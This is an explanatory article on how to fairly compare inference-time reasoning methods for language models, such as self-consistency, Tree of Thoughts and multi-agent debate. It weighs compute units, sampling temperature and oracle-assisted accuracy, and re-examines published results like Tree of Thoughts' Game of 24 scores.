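# Fair comparison of inference-time reasoning methods: compute budgets, sampling temperature and the meaning of accuracy

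## What do inference-time reasoning methods do, and what does a comparison between them claim?

An inference-time reasoning method is a procedure for getting better answers from a language model while it is in use, without changing the model itself. Some methods have the model write out its reasoning. Others draw many answers and take a vote, have the model criticise its own draft, or have several copies of it debate. Papers that introduce such a method usually compare it with an older one and report that the new one gets more questions right. Whether that result shows the new method is better depends on how much text the model wrote under each method, how randomly it picked its words, and what the researchers counted as a right answer.

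### Tokens, calls and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to OpenAI's help page, an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 300-token solution is roughly 225 words long. The input text, called the prompt, contains the question, any instructions, and often a few solved examples. The model generates its output one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text the model reads for the next step.

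A model call is one pass from a prompt to a finished output. Calls don't share memory, so if a later call needs an earlier answer, the method has to include that answer in the new prompt. Methods with many calls therefore often process a lot of input as well as generate a lot of output.

Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding and sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so ten calls with one prompt can give ten different solutions. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks an unlikely token, and greedy decoding counts as temperature 0.

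### One word problem, eight ways

Henry cycles 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The answer is 25 miles. This problem is an example from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The chain-of-thought and self-consistency outputs below are real outputs from PaLM-540B, a Google model of that time. The outputs for the other methods are made up for illustration.

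A direct answer takes one call. The model reads the question and writes a number, with no working.

Chain of thought also takes one call, but the model writes intermediate steps before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted these steps by including eight worked examples. In their illustration about a cafeteria's apples, the model wrongly answered 27 when it answered directly, but correctly answered 9 when it wrote out the steps. The steps can also contain mistakes. On the problem about Henry's trip, PaLM with greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60, overlooked the last 15 miles and answered 40.

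Self-consistency makes N calls with the same prompt, samples a separate chain each time, and returns the most frequent final answer. Counting the answers needs no further call and ignores the working. For the Henry problem, one sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached 25, so 25 would have won the vote even if a third chain had repeated the answer of 40. In their main experiments, Wang, Wei and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question, and PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%.

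Best-of-N also samples N answers, but it picks one of them instead of counting how often each appears. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions per problem. A second model, trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, then read the problem with each candidate and estimated the probability that the candidate was correct. With this method, a single answer of 25 with a high score can beat many answers of 40, which can't happen in a majority vote. A plausible wrong solution can also win. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to solutions that fool the verifier. A version that uses less compute has no trained verifier. Instead, the model that wrote the candidates reads all of them in one more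 call and picks the best.

Self-correction spends the extra calls on a single answer. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model first writes a draft. In a second call, it reads the question and the draft and writes feedback ("the last 15 miles are missing"). In a third, it reads the question and all earlier drafts and feedback, and writes a new version. That makes one call plus two per round, for up to four rounds. If the model instead approves the draft's answer of 40, nothing changes. On maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and the three models in the main results gained between 0 and 0.2 percentage points. The gains were far larger on tasks such as writing a better reply in a dialogue.

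*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model start a new attempt instead of editing the old one. The model attempts the problem, an evaluator passes or fails the attempt, and after a failure the model writes a short note on what went wrong. It then reads the question and its stored notes, usually no more than three, and tries again. Each failed round therefore adds an attempt, a verdict and a note. The method depends heavily on the evaluator, which may be a program, the model itself, or a comparison with the true answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters judged its own attempts and passed all of them, so Reflexion was reduced to a single chain of thought followed by a check.

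Tree search works on unfinished solutions. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the model proposes several possible next steps, rates how promising each one is, keeps the best few and continues from those. For Henry, the first proposals might be "the second stop is at mile 45", "40 miles remain after the first stop" and "20 + 15 = 35". The number of calls grows quickly. Suppose the search takes two steps, keeps two partial solutions, gets three proposals from each proposing call and rates every proposal three times. The first step then needs one proposing call and nine ratings, and the second needs two proposing calls and eighteen ratings, so this simple problem takes thirty calls in total.

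In multi-agent debate, several copies of one model answer separately, then each reads the others' answers and writes an updated one. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three copies and two rounds. In their example about a chest of gems, one copy first answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the other copy's solution, the first changed its answer to 560, and then to 595. The number of model calls is the number of copies times the number of rounds, and prompts get longer because they include the other copies' answers.

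The eighth way moves much of this inside one call. Developers train a model to write long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded a model for correct final answers in a prescribed format but did not prescribe how to reason. During training, the outputs grew longer and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several outputs raised it to 86.7%. The training changes the model, so it is not an inference-time method, but producing the long output is inference-time computation. Users may never see this reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes internal reasoning tokens that the model produces before its response. A single call can now use a lot of computation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026),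 in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, allowed current reasoning models up to 131,072 tokens for a single answer to a maths problem.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, sort the methods by whether the extra computation goes into extending one text, generating many complete answers, or choosing among partial solutions before any is complete. Real systems often combine these. Hariri and colleagues warn that an accuracy figure is hard to compare with others when it is reported without the full procedure that produced it.

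### What "A beats B" claims

Yao and colleagues report that tree search solved 74% of a set of number puzzles and chain of thought solved 4%, and readers take the searching to be the cause. Comparisons like this measure a difference between two accuracies, and the usual claim is that the idea behind one of the methods produced it.

In a more ordinary example, Du and colleagues tested a ChatGPT-based model on GSM8K. A single copy scored 77%, a majority vote among several copies 81%, and debate 85%. They attribute debate's advantage over voting to the agents' criticism of each other's reasoning. But three copies write only three answers for a single vote, and at least six when they debate. The published comparison doesn't show whether a vote among six or nine separate answers would also have reached 85%.

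The extra answers are a confound, which is a difference between the two methods, other than the idea under test, that could produce the gain by itself. Three confounds recur in this literature.

- **Compute.** Method A may have the model write several times as much text as method B, and more text often means more chances to reach the right answer.
- **Temperature.** One method may run greedily and the other with random sampling, as in Cobbe and colleagues' tests, which used temperature 0 for one guess and 0.7 for a hundred.
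- **The definition of accuracy.** One figure may count a question as solved if any attempt was right, or if the true answer told the method when to retry, while the other counts only the answer that the method submitted unaided.

The methods differ substantially in compute. For each of 150 GSM8K problems, Mirzaei counted everything the 1.5-billion-parameter model generated, including critiques and discarded attempts.

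| Method | Set-up | Model calls | Tokens written, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | one greedy chain | 1 | 292 |
| Reflexion | up to three rounds | 1 to 10 | 323 |
| Self-Refine | three rounds | 7 | 1,784 |
| Best-of-N | eight answers, same model picks | 9 | 2,369 |
| Multi-agent debate | three copies, two rounds | 9 | 2,539 |
| Self-consistency | sixteen chains | 16 | 4,749 |

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested whether chain of thought helps merely because the model writes more before it answers. They had models replace the working with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem, and accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. Putting the chain after the answer did not help either, so both the content and the position of the steps mattered for those models. The dots matched the length of a chain only roughly, since an equation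 is usually shorter than a chain written in full sentences. Dots are also an unusual way to use compute. A method that makes seven or nine calls uses them for more drafts and attempts, so it is most naturally compared with simply making more attempts.

### Why self-consistency is the usual control

Self-consistency runs the same prompt several times and picks the most common final answer. It involves no planning, criticism or exchange between attempts, and it needs no second model or access to the true answers. Any accuracy it adds over a single sampled chain therefore comes from repetition.

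Repeated attempts can raise accuracy a good deal. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, model each question as having a fixed chance p that one attempt gets it right. A majority of three independent attempts is then right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If Henry's problem has p = 0.6, voting raises the chance of a right answer to 65% with three attempts and 79% with fifteen. If p = 0.4 and every wrong attempt gives the same answer, 40, voting lowers the chance to 35% with three attempts and 21% with fifteen. Wrong answers often differ from one another, though, and then the right one can win with well under half of the votes. Across a whole test, accuracy rises as long as voting changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

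Self-consistency is a convenient baseline because it works with any number of samples. Researchers can plot its accuracy against compute and see what repeated sampling would have achieved with the same compute as any other method. In Mirzaei's test, its accuracy rose from 70.1% with one sampled chain to 80.9% with sixteen. Debate scored 74.0%, which was two points above the single greedy chain (72.0%) but about five points below a self-consistency vote that used as many tokens (79.2%). With 150 questions, that five-point shortfall was not statistically reliable after Mirzaei corrected for the number of methods tested.

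Wang and colleagues (2024) used self-consistency as the standard of comparison. They limited it and several published methods to the same 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, and concluded that the gains reported in the literature often came from larger budgets rather than from the methods themselves. Staying above the self-consistency curve is a real test but a fairly low one, because voting is only the simplest use of extra compute. Matching budgets also doesn't control for temperature or settle how accuracy is defined.

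The control needs at least three samples because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a vote between two can never improve on the first answer if ties go to the earlier one. It also needs answers that software can match and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct computer programs may have almost no lines in common, so for programming tasks Yang and colleagues kept whichever candidate passed the most of the example tests supplied with the problem. The control is even harder to apply when a model acts on a live system, because a failed attempt leaves its changes behind and the next attempt starts from a different state.

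## What lay behind Tree of Thoughts' 74% against 4%?

Both figures come from the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. With 4, 5, 6 and 10, one solution is 5 × (10 − 4) − 6. Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, on puzzles 901 to 1,000 from a website that ranks 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them.

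The first operation in the game uses up two of the four numbers, so a chain of thought that begins with the wrong pair can't recover unless it starts again. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step. There are also many possible sequences of operations. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) count up to 48 first operations, 24 second ones and 8 third ones, or at most 9,216 sequences.

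### How the search works

Yao (2023), in *tree of thought llm*, released the code and prompts. For the puzzle 4 5 6 10, the search runs like this:

1. GPT-4 reads the four numbers, along with a sample list of eight first steps for a different puzzle, and writes its own list. One entry might be "10 − 4 = 6 (left: 5 6 6)".
2. For each entry, GPT-4 reads only the numbers that are left, tries a few combinations, and rates the chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". It does this three times. The program converts the ratings to points (20, 1 and 0.001) and adds them up.
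3. The program keeps the five entries with the most points and drops the rest.
4. GPT-4 proposes next steps for each of the five, and the rating and dropping start again. After three operations, one number is left.
5. If that number is 24, GPT-4 writes the three steps as a single equation and rates the equation "sure" or "impossible", again three times.

If every list has eight entries, the first round takes one proposing call and 24 ratings, and the second takes five proposing calls and 120 ratings.

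The ratings are rough guesses. The rating prompt contains eight worked examples, and one of them is 5 6 6. It shows two combinations that don't reach 24 and ends with the rating "likely", although 5 × 6 − 6 is 24. If GPT-4 copied that rating three times, the correct first step, which leaves 5 6 6, would get 3 points, while a step with a single "sure" would get at least 20. Keeping five entries makes such an underrated step more likely to survive. In Yao's sample output, the search goes through 5 6 6 and solves the puzzle.

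### Who got how much compute, and who got the oracle

Yao and colleagues compared Tree of Thoughts with several simpler methods. Some of these had an oracle, meaning that they used the true result to choose which answer to count or when to stop trying.

| Method (GPT-4, 2023) | Puzzles solved | Tokens written per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4.0% | about 67 | under $0.02 | no |
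| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% | 6,700 | $0.47 | no |
| Refinement, up to ten rounds | 27% | – | – | yes, for retries |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 | yes, picks among 100 |
| Search, keeping one entry | 45% | – | – | no |
| Search, keeping five entries | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 | at most, picks among five |

The 74% and 4% figures come from the last and first rows. The search generated about 80 times as much text as a single chain of thought. Chain of thought was also the weakest baseline available, since GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the puzzles when it wrote the equation directly, without intermediate steps.

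Self-consistency is much closer to the search in compute. Its hundred chains contain slightly more generated text than the search, yet it solved only 9%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result. Temperature doesn't explain it either, since the names of the released log files show 0.7 for both the chains and the search.

Voting works poorly for this game, though, because a puzzle can have several correct equations, and each can be written in several ways. A hundred chains might include three correct equations that all look different, and a wrong equation that appears four times would get more votes than any of them.

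The best-of-100 figure avoids this problem because it counts a puzzle as solved if any chain is right. That is normally an unfair advantage, since a deployed system couldn't identify the correct answer among its hundred. In the Game of 24 it could, because the checker in Yao's code needs no answer key and only tests whether an equation uses the four given numbers and equals 24. Anyone solving these puzzles by repeated sampling would run that check on every sample, so 49% is a realistic score for the simple method and a more informative baseline than 9%. The 27% from refinement is realistic for the same reason, as GPT-4 was told after each attempt whether its equation was correct and then tried again.

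The search solved 45% even when it kept only one entry from each round and had no check on the final answer. Most of the gain over self-consistency thus came from proposing and rating single steps, and keeping more entries added the other 29 points.

### A cost that does not add up

The table above leaves out prompt tokens, which matter a good deal for a search. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI charges for a prompt only once when a user draws many samples from it. A search, however, has to send a new prompt for every state it rates.

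In 2023, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand generated tokens. The released crossword logs match these prices exactly: 789 prompt tokens and 288 generated tokens cost $0.04095. For the hundred chains, Yao and colleagues list 2,200 prompt tokens and a total cost of $0.47, which is correct at these prices when generated tokens are included. For the search, they list 1,400 prompt tokens and a total cost of $0.74, but the same calculation gives $0.37, half that amount.

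About 14,000 prompt tokens would produce the published cost, so a misplaced decimal point is a plausible explanation for the reported 1,400. The prompt lengths also support this. The rating prompt, with its eight examples, is a few hundred tokens long, so rating just the first eight entries would probably use more than 1,400 tokens. If this inference from prices and prompt lengths is right, the search processed roughly 20,000 tokens per puzzle, against about 9,000 for the hundred chains. It would then have used about twice as many tokens in total as the chains, despite generating slightly fewer.

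### One answer or five?

The search ends with up to five candidate equations. Yao and colleagues define success for a single output, which must be a valid equation that equals 24. The released code also checks candidates one at a time, so it is unclear whether a puzzle counts as solved when any candidate is correct or only when the top one is.

In Chen and colleagues' replication with open models, the search also produced up to five answers per puzzle. They warned that multiple attempts inflate the success rate, so they had every method give five answers and reported the average share that was correct. With Meta's Llama 3 70B, the search averaged 33.8%, chain of thought 10.4% and direct answers 3.5%. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the search averaged 1.3% and direct answers 2.3%. The search had some help from a filter outside the model, which removed steps with obvious errors, such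 as the wrong remaining numbers, before the model rated them.

The best evidence for GPT-4 comes from Wang and colleagues, who reran the search on the same 100 puzzles with a later version of the model. An appendix table gives three scores for each set-up without defining them. The labels suggest they are the share of puzzles whose top answer was right, the share with any right answer, and the average over all answers.

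| Set-up | Top answer | Any answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 search, keeping five | 74% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4 search, keeping three | 77% | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-4 search, keeping one | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-4, 100 chains | 17% | 56% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 search, keeping five | 25% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | 4% | 46% | 2.5% |

For the GPT-4 search, it hardly matters which of the first two scores is used. If the original 74% counted a puzzle as solved when any of five answers was correct, the top answer alone would probably have scored only a little lower. Random variation is at least as large a concern, since the original search scored 69% when Yao reran it for the public release.

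Averaging over the entries a search keeps gives 40%, but this is a poor guide to how useful the search is, because a search that keeps five entries will often find one solution and fill the other four places with failures. The narrowest of the three searches has the highest average even though it solves the fewest puzzles. Averaging does put all the methods on the same footing, and the search still scores about five times as high as the chains.

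### The re-test with two models

Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of calls and tokens to see whether the search would still beat the chains at the same budget. With GPT-4 it did, by a wide margin, although it needed a large budget to reach that lead. The chains' accuracy levelled off early.

With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, they report instead that self-consistency beat the search by a considerable margin, even after they rewrote the rating prompt to suit the model. They advise against using the search with models weaker than GPT-4.

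The appendix table only partly supports this. The chains lead by 46% to 35% when any correct answer counts, but that compares the best of a hundred attempts with the best of five. Self-consistency has to submit one answer, and when only the top answer counts, the search leads by 25% to 4%. Yao and colleagues had found a similar gap with GPT-3.5, 19% for the search and 3% for chain of thought. So the advice holds for someone who can check every equation, as in this game, but seems wrong otherwise.

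Wang and colleagues also replaced parts of the search to see which ones mattered. They first had the program choose at random which entries to keep. The top answer was never right, and at least one of the five was right in only 4% of puzzles. This is good evidence that the ratings matter, and that making five attempts at the end helps very little without them.

Next they kept GPT-4 for the proposals and used GPT-3.5 for the ratings. The share of puzzles with any right answer fell only from 76% to 72%, while the cost of running all 100 puzzles fell from $159.87 to $33.53. GPT-4's ratings had therefore made up roughly four-fifths of the cost. Asking GPT-4 for one rating instead of three lowered the share by one percentage point. With GPT-3.5 proposing and GPT-4 rating, the share was 38%, barely better than with GPT-3.5 doing both.

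Other results also indicate that good proposals matter more than good ratings. Yao and colleagues got 64% with GPT-4 proposing and GPT-3.5 rating, and 31% with the roles reversed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B scored 33.8% when it rated its own proposals and 33.4% when the 8-billion-parameter model rated them. But the rater can't be too weak. With a 2-billion-parameter rater, the score dropped to 10.8%, about the same as chain of thought.

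The bill of $159.87 works out at $1.60 per puzzle, more than twice the $0.74 in the original paper. Token prices were the same, so the two runs of nominally the same search used quite different amounts of text. A method's name and main settings therefore aren't enough to determine its cost.

### The other two tasks

The original paper has two more tasks, and neither uses the same kind of score.

In the creative writing task, GPT-4 gets four random sentences and writes four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. With Tree of Thoughts, it writes five plans, votes for the best, writes five passages from that plan and votes again. GPT-4 also rates the final passage's coherence from 1 to 10 five times, and the score is the average. Tree of Thoughts scored 7.56, chain of thought 6.93 and direct writing 6.19. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the paper's authors preferred the Tree of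 Thoughts passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, and found the rest similar.

These numbers are harder to interpret than a count of solved puzzles. The same model wrote the passages and graded them. The grading prompt in Yao's code contains the passage but not the four required sentences, so a coherent passage that ignored the instructions could still score well. Compute is also a more serious problem here than in the Game of 24. The search cost $0.32 per passage and chain of thought $0.07, and the main comparison has no baseline that writes five passages and votes for one. The gain of 0.63 points could come entirely from picking the best of several drafts, not from the planning stage.

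The third task is a set of 20 crosswords, each with 25 letters and ten words. The three scores are the shares of letters, words and whole crosswords that are correct. A single wrong letter in an otherwise perfect grid makes one word across and one word down wrong, so the grid scores 96% on letters, 80% on words and 0% on whole crosswords.

| Method | Letters | Words | Whole crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
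| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Search, oracle picks the best grid | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

On the same grids, the search scored roughly twice as high as chain of thought on letters, four times as high on words and twenty times as high on whole crosswords. The last row uses the true solution to choose among the grids that the search visited. This raised the number of completed crosswords from four to seven, so the search had found three more solutions that it did not output.

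### How much of the claim stands

For the Game of 24, the fairest comparison lets both methods check their equations. In the original experiment, Tree of Thoughts then scored 74% and a hundred chains of thought scored 49%. In the re-test, the figures were 76% and 56%. The advantage of Tree of Thoughts is therefore 20 to 25 percentage points, rather than 70.

Matching the methods on cost could in principle shrink the gap further. At the original price per chain, the $1.60 that the re-test spent on each puzzle would buy about 340 chains, and neither team sampled more than 100. But the version with GPT-3.5 as the rater largely settles the question of cost. It found a solution in 72% of puzzles for about $0.34 per puzzle, less than the $0.47 for a hundred GPT-4 chains in the original experiment. For GPT-4 on this game, searching over partial solutions beat repeated sampling at a lower price,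 with both methods allowed to check their answers.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the search itself. The program breaks the task into single operations, gives the model only the remaining numbers, and supplies worked examples of promising and hopeless positions. The chain-of-thought prompts included worked solutions but no guidance on judging positions. The game also suits the method unusually well, because it has short steps, many wrong turns and partial results that a model can easily judge. On a logic puzzle with only two options per step, Chen and colleagues measured a much smaller gain with a later 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from 40% with chain of thought to 52% with search.

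## In what unit should compute be counted?

In the Game of 24, counting prompts changes whether the tree search or the hundred chains of thought used more compute. Most comparisons of reasoning methods are ambiguous in similar ways, because methods differ in how much input the model processes, how much text it generates and how often one call has to wait for another.

The right unit depends on the purpose. For testing whether a method beats repeated sampling from the same model, the best simple measure is usually the total number of input and output tokens, with a prompt shared by several samples counted only once. Price is more useful to someone paying for an API, and elapsed time to someone waiting for an answer.

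### A vote and a debate

Suppose a question is 200 tokens long and every answer is 400 tokens. One team samples eight chains of thought and takes a majority vote. Another runs a two-round debate among three copies of the model. In the second round, each copy rereads the question and all three first-round answers.

For the vote, the model reads 8 × 200 = 1,600 tokens and writes 3,200. For the debate, it reads 3 × 200 = 600 tokens in the first round and 3 × 1,400 = 4,200 in the second, and writes 2,400 across both rounds. In the table, I stands for input tokens, O for generated tokens and P for the model's parameters, the learned numbers it calculates with.

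| Unit | Formula | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | answers written | 8 | 6 |
| Generated tokens | O | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| Input plus output tokens | I + O | 4,800 | 7,200 |
| Money, if output costs four times input | I + 4O | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Arithmetic operations, 8-billion-parameter model | about 2P(I + O) | 77 trillion | 115 trillion |
| Memory traffic, relative to the vote | given below | 1 | 1.6 |
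| Waiting time, with ample hardware | longest answer per round, added up | 400 tokens | 800 tokens |

The debate is cheaper in calls and generated tokens, costs the same money, and is more expensive in everything else.

**Model calls** are easy to count before an experiment starts, but Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend them only as a rough guide for planning. Counting calls also suits a developer whose provider limits the number of requests. A call can produce anything from a one-word verdict to many pages of reasoning, so this unit favours methods that generate a lot of text in each call.

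The number of **generated tokens** doesn't depend on the hardware or on how a supplier stores prompts, which is why Mirzaei chose it as the unit. Generating tokens is also the slow part of the work, because a model writes them one after another but can read a whole prompt at once. The unit works well when the methods read similar amounts. But it favours debate, self-correction and any method with a judge, because it doesn't count the text they reread.

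**Input plus output tokens** include the text that each copy rereads, which grows quickly in a debate. If each copy reads all the answers from the previous round, a debate with A copies, R rounds, a question of q tokens and answers of a tokens has ARq + A²(R − 1)a input tokens. The A is squared because each of the A copies reads A answers. Wang and colleagues ran debates with six copies and three rounds, or 18 calls. At the lengths in this example, such a debate would use 39,600 tokens. Eighteen separate chains would generate the same amount of text but use 10,800 tokens in total.

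Mirzaei's July 2026 study shows how much counting prompt tokens can matter. For best-of-N with eight answers, Mirzaei rebuilt the prompts from stored text and counted their tokens as well. The model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, mostly because the final call contains all eight solutions. Under self-consistency, it read only 0.22 to 0.37 tokens for every token it wrote.

Best-of-N trailed self-consistency at equal generated tokens, and by more at equal total tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap grew from 7.7 to 9.1 percentage points on GSM8K and from 8.1 to 9.3 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it grew from 14.1 to 16.8. With 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable in either unit. Changing the unit therefore widened the gap by up to about three points but did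 not reverse any ranking. Mirzaei had not stored the intermediate messages for debate and self-correction, so their total tokens can't be reported, but counting input would have to raise their token counts too.

Cost in **money** is the input price times the input tokens plus the output price times the generated tokens. It is the natural unit for a buyer, but a price change can alter the ranking of the same methods. In 2023, GPT-4's output tokens cost twice as much as its input tokens, and at that ratio the debate would cost 20% more than the vote. OpenAI priced GPT-4o's output tokens at four times its input tokens, which makes the debate and the vote cost the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a ratio of five. At those prices, the debate would cost 13.4 cents and the vote 14.1 cents.

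Wang and colleagues preferred total tokens partly because many providers at the time charged the same for input and output tokens. When output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the total is no longer a good proxy for cost.

### Prompt caching

These figures count every prompt in full, although a server can often avoid repeating the work. When a model reads a token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which the software stores in a key-value cache because the model uses them again for every later token. These numbers depend only on the token and the text before it, so if two requests begin with the same text, the server can process that opening once and use the stored numbers for both, which is called prompt caching. This covers only the text before the first difference, so the server has to process an identical paragraph again if it follows a different opening.

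Eight chains of thought for one question have the same prompt, so the server can process it once and then generate eight continuations. This lowers the vote's total from 4,800 tokens to 3,400.

The debate's savings depend on how its prompts are arranged. If all three copies receive the same text in the second round, the server can process the question and the three answers just once, and the total falls from 7,200 to 3,800. In the original debate design, however, each copy receives the other two copies' answers, so the prompts soon diverge. If only the question is shared, the total is 6,200.

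Commercial discounts have conditions of their own. OpenAI's guide sets a minimum of 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later models. The 200-token question is too short to qualify, but a 1,400-token debate prompt repeated exactly would be long enough. Storing a prompt costs 1.25 times the normal input price. The discount for reusing one can be large. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one-fortieth of the normal price, whereas OpenAI's first discount was half. Researchers can also undercount input if they read only the "input_tokens" field in Anthropic's usage record. According to Anthropic's documentation, total input is the sum of that field and two others, which together cover new, newly stored and reused tokens.

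Prompt caching helps little with Mirzaei's best-of-N because it reuses work only when a prompt starts with text the server has already processed. The final prompt lists the eight solutions one after another, so most of their text follows an opening that is new to the server.

### Arithmetic and memory traffic

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For short texts and a single model, counting operations therefore gives about the same ranking as counting total tokens. Unlike token counts, operation counts also allow comparisons between models of different sizes, because a larger model performs more operations per token.

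Arithmetic is often not what limits the speed, though. Chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, and the model has to fetch its cache again for every new token. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, give formulas for both costs when a model writes N answers to one prompt:

- operations = 2PNL<sub>out</sub> + 2rNL<sub>in</sub>L<sub>out</sub>D + rNL<sub>out</sub>²D
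- memory traffic = 2L<sub>in</sub>L<sub>out</sub>D + NL<sub>out</sub>²D

L<sub>in</sub> and L<sub>out</sub> are the lengths of the prompt and of one answer, D is the size of the cache per token, and r is a constant that depends on the model's design. The formulas cover generating the answers but not the initial processing of the prompt. The squared term arises because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The prompt term for memory has no N because all the samples can use one copy of the prompt's cache. Sadhukhan and colleagues combine operations and memory traffic into one figure by multiplying the traffic by the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to fetch one unit of memory, then adding the result to the operation count.

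Because of the squared term, one chain of 3,200 tokens causes eight times as much memory traffic as eight chains of 400 tokens, leaving the prompt aside, even though both contain the same amount of generated text. Counting generated tokens therefore understates the resources that long reasoning uses compared with voting.

Counting only arithmetic on the parameters also makes small models look more efficient than they are. By that measure, a 14-billion-parameter model writing 8,000 tokens uses about as much compute as a 4-billion-parameter model writing 24,000. Once memory traffic dominates, the small model can write only about 9,000 tokens on the same budget. In the Qwen3 family, which Sadhukhan and colleagues used for most of their tests, doubling the parameters enlarges the cache per token by only 18%. The 4-billion-parameter model's cache is therefore only about a quarter smaller per token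 than the 14-billion-parameter model's. Because traffic grows with the square of the length, the small model can write just 16% more text with the same traffic.

On problems from the 2024 AIME, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that for models below about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was better than generating longer reasoning chains or drawing more samples. The threshold was 7 billion for a second model family. Choosing models this way reduced the compute needed to reach a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

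These figures are calculated from formulas and a chip's specifications, on the assumption that a server handles many requests at once. Such a server fetches the parameters once for a whole batch, so each request's share of that traffic is very small. On a personal computer, parameter traffic can dominate, and Sadhukhan and colleagues say that smaller models may then be the better choice. Small models also become more competitive with sparse attention, in which the model reads only part of its cache. Memory traffic is therefore a useful unit for someone who runs the hardware and knows the set-up, but less useful as a general measure of a method.

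### Waiting time

Users notice waiting time. Each stage that must follow another adds the time to read the prompt and write the longest answer, plus any time in a queue. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 22.7 tokens per second for a single chain from a 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, ignoring the time to read prompts, the eight chains of the vote would take about 18 seconds if run in parallel, and the two rounds of debate about 35 seconds if the calls within each round ran in parallel. If the machine could run only one call at a time, the vote would take 141 seconds and the debate 106.

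With the same model on MATH-500, one long chain needed about a ninth as many tokens as voting to reach the same accuracy, yet it took 1.6 times as long. When serving a single user, the chip spends most of each step fetching the parameters from memory, and it can then calculate the next token for sixteen chains almost as quickly as for one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that going from one chain to sixteen improved accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no extra wait. At 64 chains, the wait grew slightly because the caches took up more memory, and accuracy improved little further.

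Self-correction can't use this parallelism within one question, since each revision needs the previous draft. On a set of problems from the HMMT, an American mathematics tournament, *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) reports 366 seconds for a vote among 128 samples and 1,382 seconds for self-refinement. The paper argues for limiting computation rather than time, because limited memory restricts how many samples a real system can run at once. This is reasonable, but limiting computation also helps the paper's own method, which works in rounds and took 1,201 seconds.

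Using far fewer tokens may not save any time. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that uses the model's confidence to decide whether to stop, recheck the answer or try another approach. With Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, the method used 95% fewer tokens than a vote among 20 samples but took 38% longer. Across eight combinations of model and test, it used at least 58% fewer tokens, while the time ranged from 43% less to 38% more. Jin and colleagues also claim a 63% saving in time, but that figure comes from a variant that starts with several parallel samples, and from only one of the eight combinations.

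The advantage of parallel methods can disappear on a busy server. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of tree search. Beam search extends several partial solutions at the same time. Monte Carlo tree search makes one attempt after another and uses the scores of earlier attempts to decide where to continue. Monte Carlo tree search generated fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate, but each attempt had to wait for the previous one.

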